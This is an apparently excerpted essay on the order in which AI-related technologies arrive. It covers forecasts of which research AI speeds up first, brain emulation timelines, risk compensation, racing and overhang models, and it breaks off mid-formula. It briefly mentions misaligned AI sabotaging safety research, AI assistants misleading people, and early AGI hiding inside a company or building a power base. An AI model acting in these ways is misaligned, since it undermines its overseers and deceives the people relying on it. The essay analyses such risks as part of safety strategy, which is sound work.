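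If AI agents spread through the economy first, people will have learned by trial and error how to manage them, but many may have lost their jobs, and different groups may be in power. If AI first changes how people find information and make decisions, people may understand their situation much better by the time AGI is close, unless their AI assistants have misled them. A map that extends as far as superintelligence therefore needs several versions of its later stages.

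Forethought also counts adoption as part of the timing, whereas players in Steiner's game only have to unlock a technology. The factors it lists include how long people will take to deploy each technology, who has a reason to push or resist it, and whether funders might deliberately favour one route because of where it leads. If funders can do this, they can partly choose the order, and Forethought would steer away from the sudden breakthrough.

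Forethought doubts that AGI will come too fast for any of this to matter, because existing systems already seem close to causing large changes and technology seldom advances in huge leaps.

### Which research will AI speed up first?

AI can now do some of the work of AI research, so the default order depends on which research it speeds up first. Suppose AI makes capabilities research ten times faster in 2030 but doesn't do the same for alignment research until 2032. In those two years, capabilities researchers would make as much progress as they would have made in twenty years at the old pace. If the dates were reversed, alignment researchers might solve the main problems before anyone badly needs the solutions.

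In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Wehner (2026) tried to forecast the order in which ten areas of research will become ten times faster, but not the dates. Wehner rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher rating means AI should speed up the area sooner. How clearly researchers can tell success from failure and how much progress depends on labour rather than computing power have the highest weights, at 2.5 each. The need for insight has a weight of 1.5, and the length of tasks has a weight of 1. The amount of training data, companies' incentive to automate the area, and the risk that a misaligned AI would sabotage the work each have a weight of 0.5 or less.

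For each rating, Wehner skimmed papers and made a judgement, then averaged it with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving the human judgement five-thirds the weight of the models'. The weighted averages were as follows:

| Area | Kind | What researchers do | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent scaffolding | Capabilities | Build software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks | 7.35 |
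| Training and inference efficiency | Capabilities | Make models cheaper to train and run | 7.09 |
| Data generation | Capabilities | Produce and select training data | 6.22 |
| Post-training | Capabilities | Improve a model after its initial training | 6.21 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Safety | Test whether models could do serious harm | 5.93 |
| AI control | Safety | Limit the damage an untrustworthy model could do | 5.78 |
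| Interpretability | Safety | Work out what happens inside a model | 5.53 |
| Pre-training algorithms | Capabilities | Improve the initial training on huge datasets | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | Supervise models on work that people struggle to check | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | Work out in principle what would make AI safe | 4.04 |

Capabilities research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21, so Wehner expects most capabilities areas to speed up first. This result is more fragile than it appears in the table, because the two most heavily weighted factors nearly cancel out. Capabilities research averages higher for clear feedback (7.5 against 3.4), but safety research averages higher for depending on labour (8.1 against 4.5). Most of the remaining gap comes from the need for insight, the risk of sabotage and companies' incentives. The two overall averages would be equal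 if the weight on labour and computing power were a little more than doubled.

Wehner acknowledges that the forecast took about a week, that the weights are very uncertain, and that an advance in AI might speed up every area at almost the same time. Wehner also acknowledges that the model leaves out human bottlenecks and the possibility that researchers will move between areas. However, Wehner reports that the conclusion stays roughly the same for any threshold from a twofold to a thirtyfold speedup, and that it still holds without the risk of sabotage.

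A commenter made a good objection to Wehner's rating of capabilities and alignment research as about equal on task length. Capabilities researchers need to measure how capable models are. Once models can do most tasks that take a week, the obvious test of a new model takes a week or more, so researchers must either find a way to run it faster or rely on a quicker substitute. Many areas of alignment research could still make progress with tasks that take minutes or hours. The commenter granted that the objection doesn't apply to research on making models cheaper to train and run. If the objection is right, the order could change as models improve, which a single score for each area can't show.

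Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, expects falling behind on safety to be most dangerous when AI is mildly or moderately superintelligent, because the "safety tax" peaks then. This tax is the investment in safety that people need to make to stay safe as a technology becomes more powerful. Cotton-Barratt expects it to be fairly low for the first AGI, because a system only about as clever as people would find it hard to build an independent power base or to hide inside an AI company that was looking for it. The tax should also be lower by the time of strong superintelligence, because earlier systems will have worked out much of the theory of aligning their successors.

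Automation is also likely to be most uneven during this period. Before it, people automate different fields at human speed, so none can get very far ahead. After it, AI can automate almost anything, and each field's pace depends on how much computing power people give it. During it, AI may be superhuman at some kinds of research and mediocre at others. Cotton-Barratt suspects capabilities research will lead, partly because it has better metrics and partly because alignment research may need philosophical skill to recognise which directions are safe.

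Will Aldred questioned whether that skill would arrive by the end of the period, giving only a 30% or 40% chance that even a superintelligence trying to do what people want would be philosophically competent by default. Cotton-Barratt replied that alignment needs the narrower skill of reasoning about factual questions whose answers nobody can yet check. Developers could train for this on simpler problems with known answers. If Cotton-Barratt is right about the peak, anyone mapping these technologies should pay particular attention to what arrives just before it, such as automated safety research and tools that help rival companies or governments coordinate.

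### Brain emulation before or after AGI

*Whole brain emulation* means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. Some people would like it to arrive before other kinds of AGI, because a mind copied from a human brain might have human values without anyone solving alignment. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) discusses speeding up emulation for this reason. The strategy would work only if AGI is not extremely close, a concerted effort can make emulation arrive much sooner, and the effort doesn't create other dangers.

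People used to disagree about whether whole brain emulation or AGI would arrive first mainly because they disagreed about when AGI would arrive. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives Sandberg's median date for emulation as 2064. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson, an economist, puts human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several. Together, these two estimates put emulation first. Most researchers expected AGI sooner than Hanson did, and so expected it to arrive before emulation. After 2026, it is very hard to defend the view that human-level AI is a century or more away.

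At the workshop, Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome argued that people could upload a human brain within five years. He thought scanning every synapse (connection between neurons) would take less than a year and cost under $100 million. He also thought transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, could learn to interpret the scan. David Dalrymple presented a plan to fit a ten-year AI timeline. The field is also small enough for extra effort to make a difference. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on emulation, and that one person joining or leaving could profoundly affect the field's course.

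But McIntyre's five years end in 2028, and the latest milestone, described in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), is a wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. An emulation also needs recordings of neurons' activity and mathematical models that reproduce that activity. Schons (2026) reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that nobody has recorded more than half of a tiny worm's roughly 300 neurons at once. Schons's optimistic estimate is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, with a margin of error of 20 to 50 years for the human one. AI will speed up parts of the work, but the project has dozens of interdependent steps, and many involve handling tissue, where chemistry sets the pace.

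AGI is therefore much more likely to arrive first by default. Whole-brain emulation would probably overtake it only if AI were delayed for a long time. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) starts from Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that AGI will come "this decade or bust". If today's rapid growth in computing power ends without producing AGI, the wait could be long enough for emulation to catch up. This is a reason to keep some people working on emulation, but not to expect it to arrive first.

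Trying to reverse the order could also backfire. Steiner asks who else would want the research, and in this case AI companies would. Before completing an emulation, researchers would probably learn how parts of the brain work. A company that understood how the cortex learns could build the same method into an AI without the motives that make people kind. Foresight Institute records this worry but reports no consensus on it. A defender of brain mapping can reply that a wiring diagram doesn't by itself reveal how neurons learn, and might help explain where human motives come from. If so, wiring maps and models of learning should be separate nodes, and a funder could support one without the other.

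It isn't clear that emulation is a safe end state. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people, so they wouldn't preserve anyone's personality, and nobody could copy a particular person whom others already trust. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that if emulation came first, people would probably still face a second dangerous transition when more powerful AI arrived. Schons began studying emulation mainly to reduce the risks of AI, but now doubts it will help much because AI is moving so fast.

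### How maps go wrong

People forecasting which technologies will arrive first can mistake the current way of doing something for the only way. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that mapping the connections in a mouse's brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and having people check the computer's tracing of each neuron would cost $7–21 billion. By 2026, Schons thought the job might take about five years and cost $100 million, or perhaps a few hundred million.

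Three new methods have made brain mapping more practical. Researchers can now expand brain tissue to about twenty times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes can show details that once required electron microscopes. They can also give each neuron its own colour, which makes it easier to follow. A tracing program called PATHFINDER reduces the amount of human checking by a factor of about 80. A technology map that listed "enough human checkers" as a prerequisite, rather than "accurate tracing", would not have allowed for this last advance.

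Scale can also make a prerequisite unnecessary. A map of AI drawn thirty years ago might have had separate nodes for grammar, translation and common-sense knowledge, each requiring its own theory. Large language models acquired much of all three when developers trained one general kind of network with vastly more text and computing power, and the developers didn't need a neuroscientific explanation of how people do it.

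Scale can't replace everything. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain, but they had to guess the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show individual cells. Schons thinks the main obstacle to brain emulation is a shortage of biological data, which more processors won't fix. When mapping which technologies would arrive first, it helps to ask whether money can already buy more of what each one lacks. Money could buy more of what language models needed, but it mostly can't yet buy the data that brain emulation needs.

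Some nodes have no clear moment of arrival. After the male fly's wiring map came out, people posted videos of virtual flies playing *Beat Saber* and *Doom*. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find don't connect what the fly senses to what it does. The creator of the *Beat Saber* fly acknowledged that it had trained too heavily on one song and couldn't play others. An earlier model from Berkeley did reproduce how real flies respond to sugar, but only with most of the virtual brain switched off. Someone could reasonably mark "fly emulation" as partly unlocked or as still years away.

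A threshold can hide the same problem in a forecast. Suppose AI makes safety research five times faster from the start of 2028, while capabilities research continues at its old pace until the start of 2030 and then becomes ten times faster. Only capabilities research reaches Wehner's tenfold threshold. Yet by the end of 2030, safety researchers have done the equivalent of fifteen years' work at the old pace, against twelve for capabilities researchers. Capabilities research doesn't move ahead until 2031. Wehner acknowledges that total progress matters, not the date on which a field crosses an arbitrary threshold.

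### How predictable are advances?

Even with the right nodes and arrows, the dates may be very hard to forecast. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) tracked 204 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, using about 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components. For each capability, it measured the level that only the best 1% of products reached, and counted an advance whenever the record for that level improved by more than about 26% between one observed year and the next.

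Progress came in jumps. Of the 63 episodes of advance in 29 closely examined capabilities, 49 lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79% of the improvement on average. Choosing periods that begin with an advance exaggerates this figure, but it is still far above the third that steady progress would produce. These jumps make an average rate of progress a poor guide to what will happen in a given year, but they aren't evidence for a sudden leap to superintelligence, since an improvement of 26% is modest.

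M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to predict the advances with two models. The simpler model used four facts about each capability's own history, and the richer one added twenty facts about the market, including competition between manufacturers and changes in the products behind the leaders. For each year from 2005 to 2023, they trained both models on earlier years and used them to estimate which capabilities would advance next.

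The richer model did worse in 15 of the 19 years. It was also overconfident. Advances it gave a 30% to 40% chance happened only 10% of the time, though it made just 40 such predictions. The simple model did poorly too. Its Brier score, which measures the error in its probabilities, was 0.098. A forecaster who gave every capability an 11% chance every year would have scored slightly better, at about 0.0975, but could only have known to choose 11% in hindsight.

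This suggests that more detail about who is working on each node won't make predicted dates more accurate. It isn't conclusive, because a catalogue lists what firms have already put on sale, not what their laboratories are doing or what customers would pay for. The study covers only electronics and didn't test expert judgement. It also didn't test predictions of which of two technologies would arrive first, which can be much easier to make. For example, nobody can say with any confidence when a complete emulation of a fly or a human will arrive, but almost everyone who works on them expects the fly to come first.

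## Why the same research can help in one setting and harm in another

The same technology can be good in one version of the future and bad in another. We can see why by adding dates to a small version of Steiner's game.

Suppose technology A arrives in year 10 by default, and hasty developers finish unsafe AI two years after they get A. Safe AI takes only one year to build, but its builders need both A and a theory of how to make AI safe, which is due in year 9. By default they can start in year 10 and finish in year 11, a year before unsafe AI arrives.

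If a research group unlocks A today, unsafe AI arrives in year 2. Safe AI still needs the theory and arrives in year 10, so unlocking A is harmful. If the group unlocks A in year 9 instead, safe AI arrives in year 10 and unsafe AI in year 11. Safe AI would have arrived first anyway, so unlocking A is neutral.

The result changes if there is also a route to unsafe AI that doesn't need A, which developers will finish in year 10.5. By default, safe AI arrives too late, in year 11. Unlocking A in year 9 brings safe AI forward to year 10, before unsafe AI, so unlocking A is beneficial.

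| A arrives in | Route around A | Safe AI | Unsafe AI | Effect of unlocking A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 10 (default) | No | Year 11 | Year 12 | |
| Year 0 | No | Year 10 | Year 2 | Harmful |
| Year 9 | No | Year 10 | Year 11 | Neutral |
| Year 10 (default) | Yes | Year 11 | Year 10.5 | |
| Year 9 | Yes | Year 10 | Year 10.5 | Beneficial |

If A arrives in year a, safe AI arrives in year max(a, 9) + 1. Without the extra route, safe AI arrives first whenever a is later than 8; with it, only when a is between 8 and 9.5. A group that could unlock A at any time should therefore wait until after year 8, but not much longer. Steiner similarly advises in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* that researchers should sometimes delay work because of its dual uses, but that doing nothing is almost never the best strategy.

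Labeling research "safety" or "capabilities" is a poor guide to whether it helps. When the extra route exists and A is due in year 10, finishing the safety theory early achieves nothing, because the builders of safe AI still have to wait for A. Bringing A forward by a year wins the game, although most people would call that capabilities research.

In practice nobody knows these dates. Let q be the chance that the route around A exists, and r the chance that the safety theory slips from year 9 to year 10.5. If the route exists and the theory is on time, unlocking A in year 9 turns a loss into a win. If there is no such route and the theory is late, it turns a win into a loss, because unsafe AI arrives in year 11 and safe AI in year 11.5. In the other two cases it changes nothing. If the two chances are independent, the value of unlocking A in year 9 is

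V(A) = q(1 − r) − (1 − q)r = q − r

So two researchers can agree about everything A does and still disagree about whether to unlock it, because one worries more about the other route and the second worries more about a late theory.

Real developers react to research, rather than keeping to a fixed timetable as assumed so far. They may take more risks when a technology becomes safer, or catch up quickly after a period of slow progress. Either reaction can make otherwise helpful research harmful.

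### Taking more risk when AI is safer

*Risk compensation* means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each step less dangerous. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little or no such effect, though there is strong evidence of it in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series.

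*Notes on risk compensation* models a single AI developer with no competitors. Let S be the amount of safety work that people outside the company have done. Let C be how capable the company's AI is and how widely the company deploys it, measured by the benefit to the company. The chance that humanity survives is

P = e^(−C/S)

The company's payoff is C + k if humanity survives and zero if it doesn't, so k is how much better the company considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The company chooses C to maximise e^(−C/S) × (C + k). Setting the derivative to zero gives C = S − k, and therefore

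P = e^(−(1 − k/S))

as long as S is greater than k. If S is smaller, the company builds nothing dangerous and survival is certain.

When k is zero, the chance of survival is about 37% no matter how much safety work anyone does, because the company responds to each improvement by building something proportionally more powerful. When k is positive, as it is for anyone who prefers life without AI to extinction, the company's response more than cancels each improvement, so safety work makes survival less likely. Safety work helps in this model only if the company thinks life without AI would be worse than the catastrophe.

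The figures below assume that k is 1. In the last two columns, C can't go above 3, because the company has nothing more to gain from greater capability.

| Safety work (S) | C, no limit | Survival, no limit | C, limit of 3 | Survival, limit of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

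The company is acting rationally, because without a limit its expected payoff rises from 1 to about 4 as S goes from 1 to 10, even though the chance of survival drops by more than half.

A company will fully offset a safety improvement only if it has much more to gain from greater capability. This explains why flying became safer in the end. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes. But once planes were safe enough for ordinary travel, further improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers would gain little from a more reckless pilot. A NASCAR driver can often gain a lot by going slightly faster, so better protection is more likely to lead to faster driving.

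A full offset also requires safety work to let the company increase capability without increasing risk, so that doubling S lets it double C at the same risk. The exact curve matters less. For example, if P is 1 − C²/S and k is zero, the company sets C so that survival is two-thirds likely, whatever the value of S. But some research makes a moderately capable system much safer and does little for the most powerful ones. The company then has less reason to build something more powerful, so *Notes on risk compensation* recommends this kind of work, other things being equal.

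One commenter on the post doubted that any of this applied to AI, because companies showed little sign of holding back for safety. If they are already going as fast as they can, better safety methods can't make them go faster. The post's author mostly agreed about the AI of the time, but expected restraint to matter more once developers could build systems that offered enormous benefits at a large risk. The commenter also pointed out that much safety research helps developers agree about how great the danger is. Such agreement makes it less likely that the most optimistic developer will go ahead while the others wait, so the research may be valuable in the situation where risk compensation would otherwise be worst.

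In the model, a developer can also be wrong about how much safety work has been done. If it always believes there has been twice as much as there really has, it sets C at 2S − k, and survival without a limit falls from 47% to 17% in the row of the table where S is 4. Overselling a safety method can therefore do more harm than the method does good.

The post's author thinks risk compensation is usually only partial in practice. People take time to notice that something has become safer and change their behavior, and in the meantime they are better protected. The delay also makes risk compensation hard to measure. A researcher who sees no change in a company's plans a month after publishing a safety paper has learned very little about what the company will do in three years.

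### Safe enough for the developer

A safety advance can do harm even if it doesn't make the developer choose a more powerful system. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which an AI is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for society to benefit.

Suppose a developer gains 10 from deploying a system and loses 100 if there is a disaster. It will deploy the system when the risk is below 10%. Society gains 20 from deployment but would lose 10,000 in a disaster, so it benefits only when the risk is below 0.2%. If the risk starts at 12%, the developer won't deploy. Research that cuts the risk to 5% therefore leads to a harmful deployment, while research that cuts it to 0.1% leads to a beneficial one.

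A regulator with the power to refuse a licence could keep the system off the market until it was safe enough for society, and both pieces of research would then be useful. Guest and colleagues recommend licensing for this reason. They don't think the valley is an argument against alignment work in general, and they expect such work to be very beneficial if people take precautions.

As with the dangerous cleaning robot, this harm counts against the technology itself, because the developer still follows its old policy of deploying whenever it expects to gain.

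### What competition adds

Companies also take risks to beat their rivals. The group Modeling Cooperation built an interactive version of a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. The group imagines a breakthrough in AI safety that every company and government learns about. In this scenario, the AI systems on the market several years later are as risky as before.

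The same research can help or harm because companies face a *safety-performance tradeoff*. At any given time, each level of safety limits how capable a system a company can build. After a safety breakthrough, a company can build a system with the same performance and less risk, or accept the old risk and get better performance. A company that expects its rivals to choose performance has a strong reason to do so too.

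Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give equations for a closely related model. Each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety, using Xₚ for the first and Xₛ for the second. Its performance p and safety s are

p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

s is the odds against the developer causing a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance that it doesn't cause one. A and B measure how productive the two kinds of work are, while α and β measure how quickly each kind improves with more computing power. A larger θ makes it harder to keep a system safe as its performance rises. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of everyone's total performance. The developer weighs that chance against its losses in a disaster and the cost of computing power.

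A safety breakthrough raises A. If A doubles and θ is 1, a developer can double its performance, spend as much on safety as before and end up with the same odds of disaster. But if β is 0.5, doubling performance takes four times as much computing power. A developer may find that too expensive and settle for a smaller increase, which preserves part of the safety gain. Modeling Cooperation points out that the whole gain remains when further performance is prohibitively expensive. Small safety improvements may therefore do the most good among reckless companies, which are already pushing performance as far as they can.

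In the web app's model, total risk can rise after a safety breakthrough, but only if the breakthrough works at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula to determine who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers such a rise highly unlikely in practice, so the main worry in this model is that a breakthrough will achieve less than its discoverers hope.

Under the same equations, research that makes computing cheaper can either help or harm. If a developer increases both kinds of computing power by a factor of c, its odds of safety change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the developer uses four times as much of each kind of computing power. If θ is 0.5, odds of 4 to 1 improve to 5.7 to 1. If θ is 2, they fall to 2 to 1. Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for identical developers and found that cheaper computing makes the world less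 safe exactly when θ is greater than α/β. A very large saving for only one developer has a different effect, because that developer can get far ahead of its rivals and still have plenty to spend on safety.

### A race between two states

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a case in which safety research can make a disaster much more likely. Two states race to use a new technology, and each state's knowledge of it can rise from level 1 to level 3. In each period, a state can wait or use a version of the technology up to its level. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race. A state that uses the most powerful version it can build has a probability δ₀ of causing a disaster for both sides. If it uses a version one level lower, the probability is smaller, δ₁. At level 3 there is no danger.

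A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers it by e, which measures the enmity between the states. Because e is less than 1, both would rather lose the race than have a disaster. They take risks anyway, because waiting gives the other side a chance to win.

In one example, e is 0.3 and δ₁ is 5%. One state starts at level 2 and its rival at level 1, and each has a 25% chance of moving up a level in each period. Using a level 1 version fails harmlessly half the time, and using a level 2 version does so 5% of the time. For these settings, the table shows how the overall chance of disaster changes with δ₀ if the states settle on the safest pair of strategies that neither would want to abandon.

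| Risk of using the most powerful version (δ₀) | What the states do | Overall chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22% | Both wait. If the laggard catches up, both use a weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses a weaker version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both use their most powerful version | 9% |
| 16% | Both use their most powerful version from the start | 17% |
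| 6% | Both use their most powerful version from the start | 6% |

Research that lowers δ₀ from 22% to 16% makes each attempt safer but more than quadruples the overall risk, because both states stop being cautious. After that, further research lowers the overall risk, because the states can't become any more reckless. But the race is still more dangerous with δ₀ at 6% than at 22%.

When e is 0.6, the states hold back only if their most powerful versions are even riskier. A modest safety advance is therefore more likely to help bitter enemies, who are already taking every available risk, than to help moderate rivals who have been showing some restraint. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers may sometimes do better to wait until they can make a large improvement, or to make a weaker system safer so that states will use it instead.

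In the model, research that helps a laggard catch up can also make a disaster more or less likely, depending partly on the level of enmity. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology works fairly well, the laggard gambles on it before understanding it properly. Helping it draw level makes a disaster less likely, because it can then get similar performance at less risk and so is more careful. If enmity is only moderate, the laggard would have waited without help, and helping it catch up makes a disaster more likely.

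An experiment offers some support for the idea that a laggard can be dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people choose unsafe development mainly because of the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or their position in the race. It varied the maximum private risk across three treatments and found that falling behind drove people to choose unsafe development. But players in a simplified game don't face the consequences that a government or AI company would, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

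Safety research can also affect which companies lead AI development. The forum post *technical ai safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that cautious companies slow down because they adopt the safeguards researchers recommend, while reckless companies ignore them. The reckless companies then pull ahead, attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their own research. The post proposes regulation that makes every company adopt the safeguards.

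The post's author acknowledges that the weakest premise may be that safety slows companies down. Whether it does depends a great deal on the research. A paper showing that companies need another month of testing would slow the cautious ones, but a paper showing how to do the existing tests in a day would let them keep up, and might persuade some of their rivals to run the tests too.

### Budgets and risk limits

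Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* assumes that a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Someone who wants more safety can either persuade the developer to give up more usefulness, which increases the safety budget, or invent techniques that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness.

Whether a better technique leads to risk compensation depends on what the developer holds fixed. Suppose that giving up 10% of an AI's usefulness reduces the risk from 8% to 4%, and that a new technique would reduce it to 2% with the same loss of usefulness. If the developer still gives up 10%, the risk falls to 2%. If the developer considers 4% acceptable, it gives up less usefulness or builds a more powerful system, and the risk stays at 4%. Developers in the safety-performance models fall between these extremes because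 they reconsider both risk and performance after each advance.

Redwood Research considers a rule that would forbid companies from imposing more than a certain risk of AI takeover per year, which would give them a reason to choose the most cost-effective safety measures. But once the rule was the only limit on companies, better safety techniques would let them build more powerful systems while the risk stayed at the legal limit. Redwood Research doubts that such a rule is likely, because it expects companies to impose risks so high that they would seem insane to regulators.

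The budget model fits best when the developer is reasonable but in a hurry, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. It also fits when employees who understand the dangers can bargain with management over which precautions to take. In the first case, even capabilities research can improve safety, because a bigger lead gives the developer more time for precautions. Redwood Research expects this benefit to be smaller than it first appears, since discoveries spread between companies through products, new hires, conversation and hacking.

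The model fails when a company adopts safety measures to satisfy a third party. If poorly informed employees are complaining, for example, the company will choose whatever calms them with the least effort. An excellent safety technique may then have no effect because nobody outside the company can tell whether it is being used properly, and a weaker technique that an outside assessor can check may do more good. Redwood Research gives this as one reason for its interest in AI control. Predicting the effect of a safety advance therefore requires knowing who is pressuring the developer, as well as how well the technique works.

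### Slower now, faster later

Delay can also change the outcome in the example of technology A. Suppose computing power keeps growing while developers wait for A, so that each year's delay beyond year 10 takes three months off the two years they need to build unsafe AI. Safe AI still takes a year because its builders need that long for testing. If A arrives in year 15, unsafe AI follows nine months later, three months before safe AI. If there is no route around A, safe AI would have come first had A arrived in year 10.

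This is a simple case of the *overhang argument*, which holds that slowing AI progress now will make later progress faster and more abrupt. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used it to defend early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs. RLHF made AI systems more useful, and critics complained that this hastened dangerous AI, though by how much is disputed. Christiano replied that without RLHF, people would have underestimated what AI systems could do, and progress would have been more abrupt once they found out.

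He also expects most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, because they can then study realistic failures. On this view, the year in which AI goes from weak to slightly less weak is a poor time for safety research, and it may be worth giving up some of that time if doing so slows progress near the danger point.

Suppose AI starts at level 0 and improves by one level a year as chips get better. A new technique would add two levels at once. Safety researchers can do their best work from level 7 onwards, and AI becomes dangerous at level 10.

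| Developers adopt the technique in | AI reaches level 7 in | AI becomes dangerous in | Time for the best safety work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 8 | 3 years |
| Year 7 | Year 7 | Year 8 | 1 year |
| Year 9 | Year 7 | Year 9 | 2 years |
| Never | Year 7 | Year 10 | 3 years |

Withholding the technique until year 7 is the worst choice here, because it doesn't delay dangerous AI at all and safety researchers lose two of their three best years. But if nobody else ever finds the technique, dangerous AI arrives two years later and safety researchers lose nothing. Christiano's argument therefore depends on other people finding the technique at a bad time. If someone would have found it in year 4 anyway, the first group's publishing in year 0 doesn't change the last two columns.

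The AI company Conjecture replied in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that there is no clear difference between removing an overhang and discovering a new capability. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. For a few years, the method was known mainly to a small circle around the text game *AI Dungeon*. When it became widely known, AI companies trained their models to reason this way, which made the models significantly more capable. Conjecture argued that progress was much slower while few people knew about the method, and that publicising it sooner would only have brought dangerous AI closer.

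The example partly supports both sides. The delay lasted for years, so secrecy did hold back progress. But companies then exploited the method quickly, which is what we would expect if Christiano is right. To settle the question, someone would have to estimate whether AI eventually caught up to where it would have been if everyone had known about the method from the start.

Conjecture also argues that a small gain early on an exponential curve has large consequences later. This is true of the level of capability but misleading about when each level arrives. If capability doubles every year, a one-time gain of 5% makes every later level arrive about 26 days sooner. The shift grows only if the gain also speeds up later progress, for example by attracting investment.

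Conjecture's better argument is that nobody can say in advance which combination of model and technique will be dangerous, so every attempt to use up an overhang risks using up the safety margin too. Conjecture adds that researchers can win money and prestige by advancing capabilities, and that any one group can go ahead without the others' agreement. It therefore wants overwhelming evidence from anyone who claims that advancing capabilities will help alignment. This seems a reasonable demand of someone who profits from the work, but it doesn't show that the overhang argument is wrong.

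### Evidence since 2025

Newer work suggests that the overhang argument depends on what has slowed down. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts from the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, while the computing power developers used grew exponentially. The forecast assumes that researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so slower growth in computing power also slows the discovery of better algorithms.

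Under OpenAI's own spending projections, the forecast date when AI agents can complete one-month tasks half the time moves from 2029 to 2033. The delays are longer for harder tasks and higher reliability standards. The dates are mainly illustrative, but the mechanism is important. If a shortage of computing power slows everything down, no large stock of unused computing power or untested ideas builds up, so there is less to catch up on.

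If AI companies stop research while they or their suppliers keep installing chips, the overhang is much larger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a period in which AI improves until it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, a company uses half its computing power for capabilities research and 5% for safety research, and the period lasts 18 months. If the company pauses capabilities research, it can continue safety research and will know more about safety when it reaches each later level of capability. But it also spends longer at dangerous levels, where something could go wrong at any time. The pause reduces total risk only if the extra knowledge lowers the risk by more than the extra time raises it.

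*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same model and also assumes that installed computing power keeps growing whatever the company does, so the company has more computing power after a pause than before it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates that the company then passes each later milestone faster than it would have without the pause. A three-month pause therefore delays the next milestone by three months but the end of the period by less.

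Faster progress after the pause can reduce risk in this model. Each step up in capability adds some risk regardless of speed. The rest of the risk depends on how long the company spends at each level, so moving faster reduces it. In one calculation from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the total risk, but if the pause begins earlier, the time saved at later levels can make up for the time lost.

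Faster progress increases total risk only if monthly risk rises more than in proportion to speed. Suppose a company passes through a level twice as fast. If its monthly risk doubles, its total risk at that level stays about the same. If monthly risk triples because tired staff skip tests or miss warnings, total risk rises by about half. The overhang argument depends on something like the second case, and these models don't establish how risk changes with speed in real companies.

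*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives one reason to expect fast progress to be dangerous. If AI improves twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to use the systems at each level before better ones replace them. Competition also gives companies a reason to move people and AI systems from safety to capabilities research. This argument for slowing down shares a premise with Christiano's argument for going faster early on, that time with advanced systems is especially valuable for safety. A delay gives researchers more of this time if it lasts until they have those systems, but less if it ends in a rush just as the systems arrive.

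## Estimating how much earlier a technology arrives

In the example of technology A, a research group could bring a prerequisite of safe AI forward by a year. A single paper's *arrival shift*, meaning how much earlier or later it makes a technology available, is more likely to be a few days or weeks. Researchers can estimate it from their share of the work in a field, or from how long someone else would have taken to get the same result.

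### A share of the effort

Suppose a project adds a fraction s to the effort going into a subfield for a time D. Let r be the response of progress to effort, so that 1% more effort makes the subfield advance r% faster. The subfield then reaches its next milestone earlier by about

s × D × r

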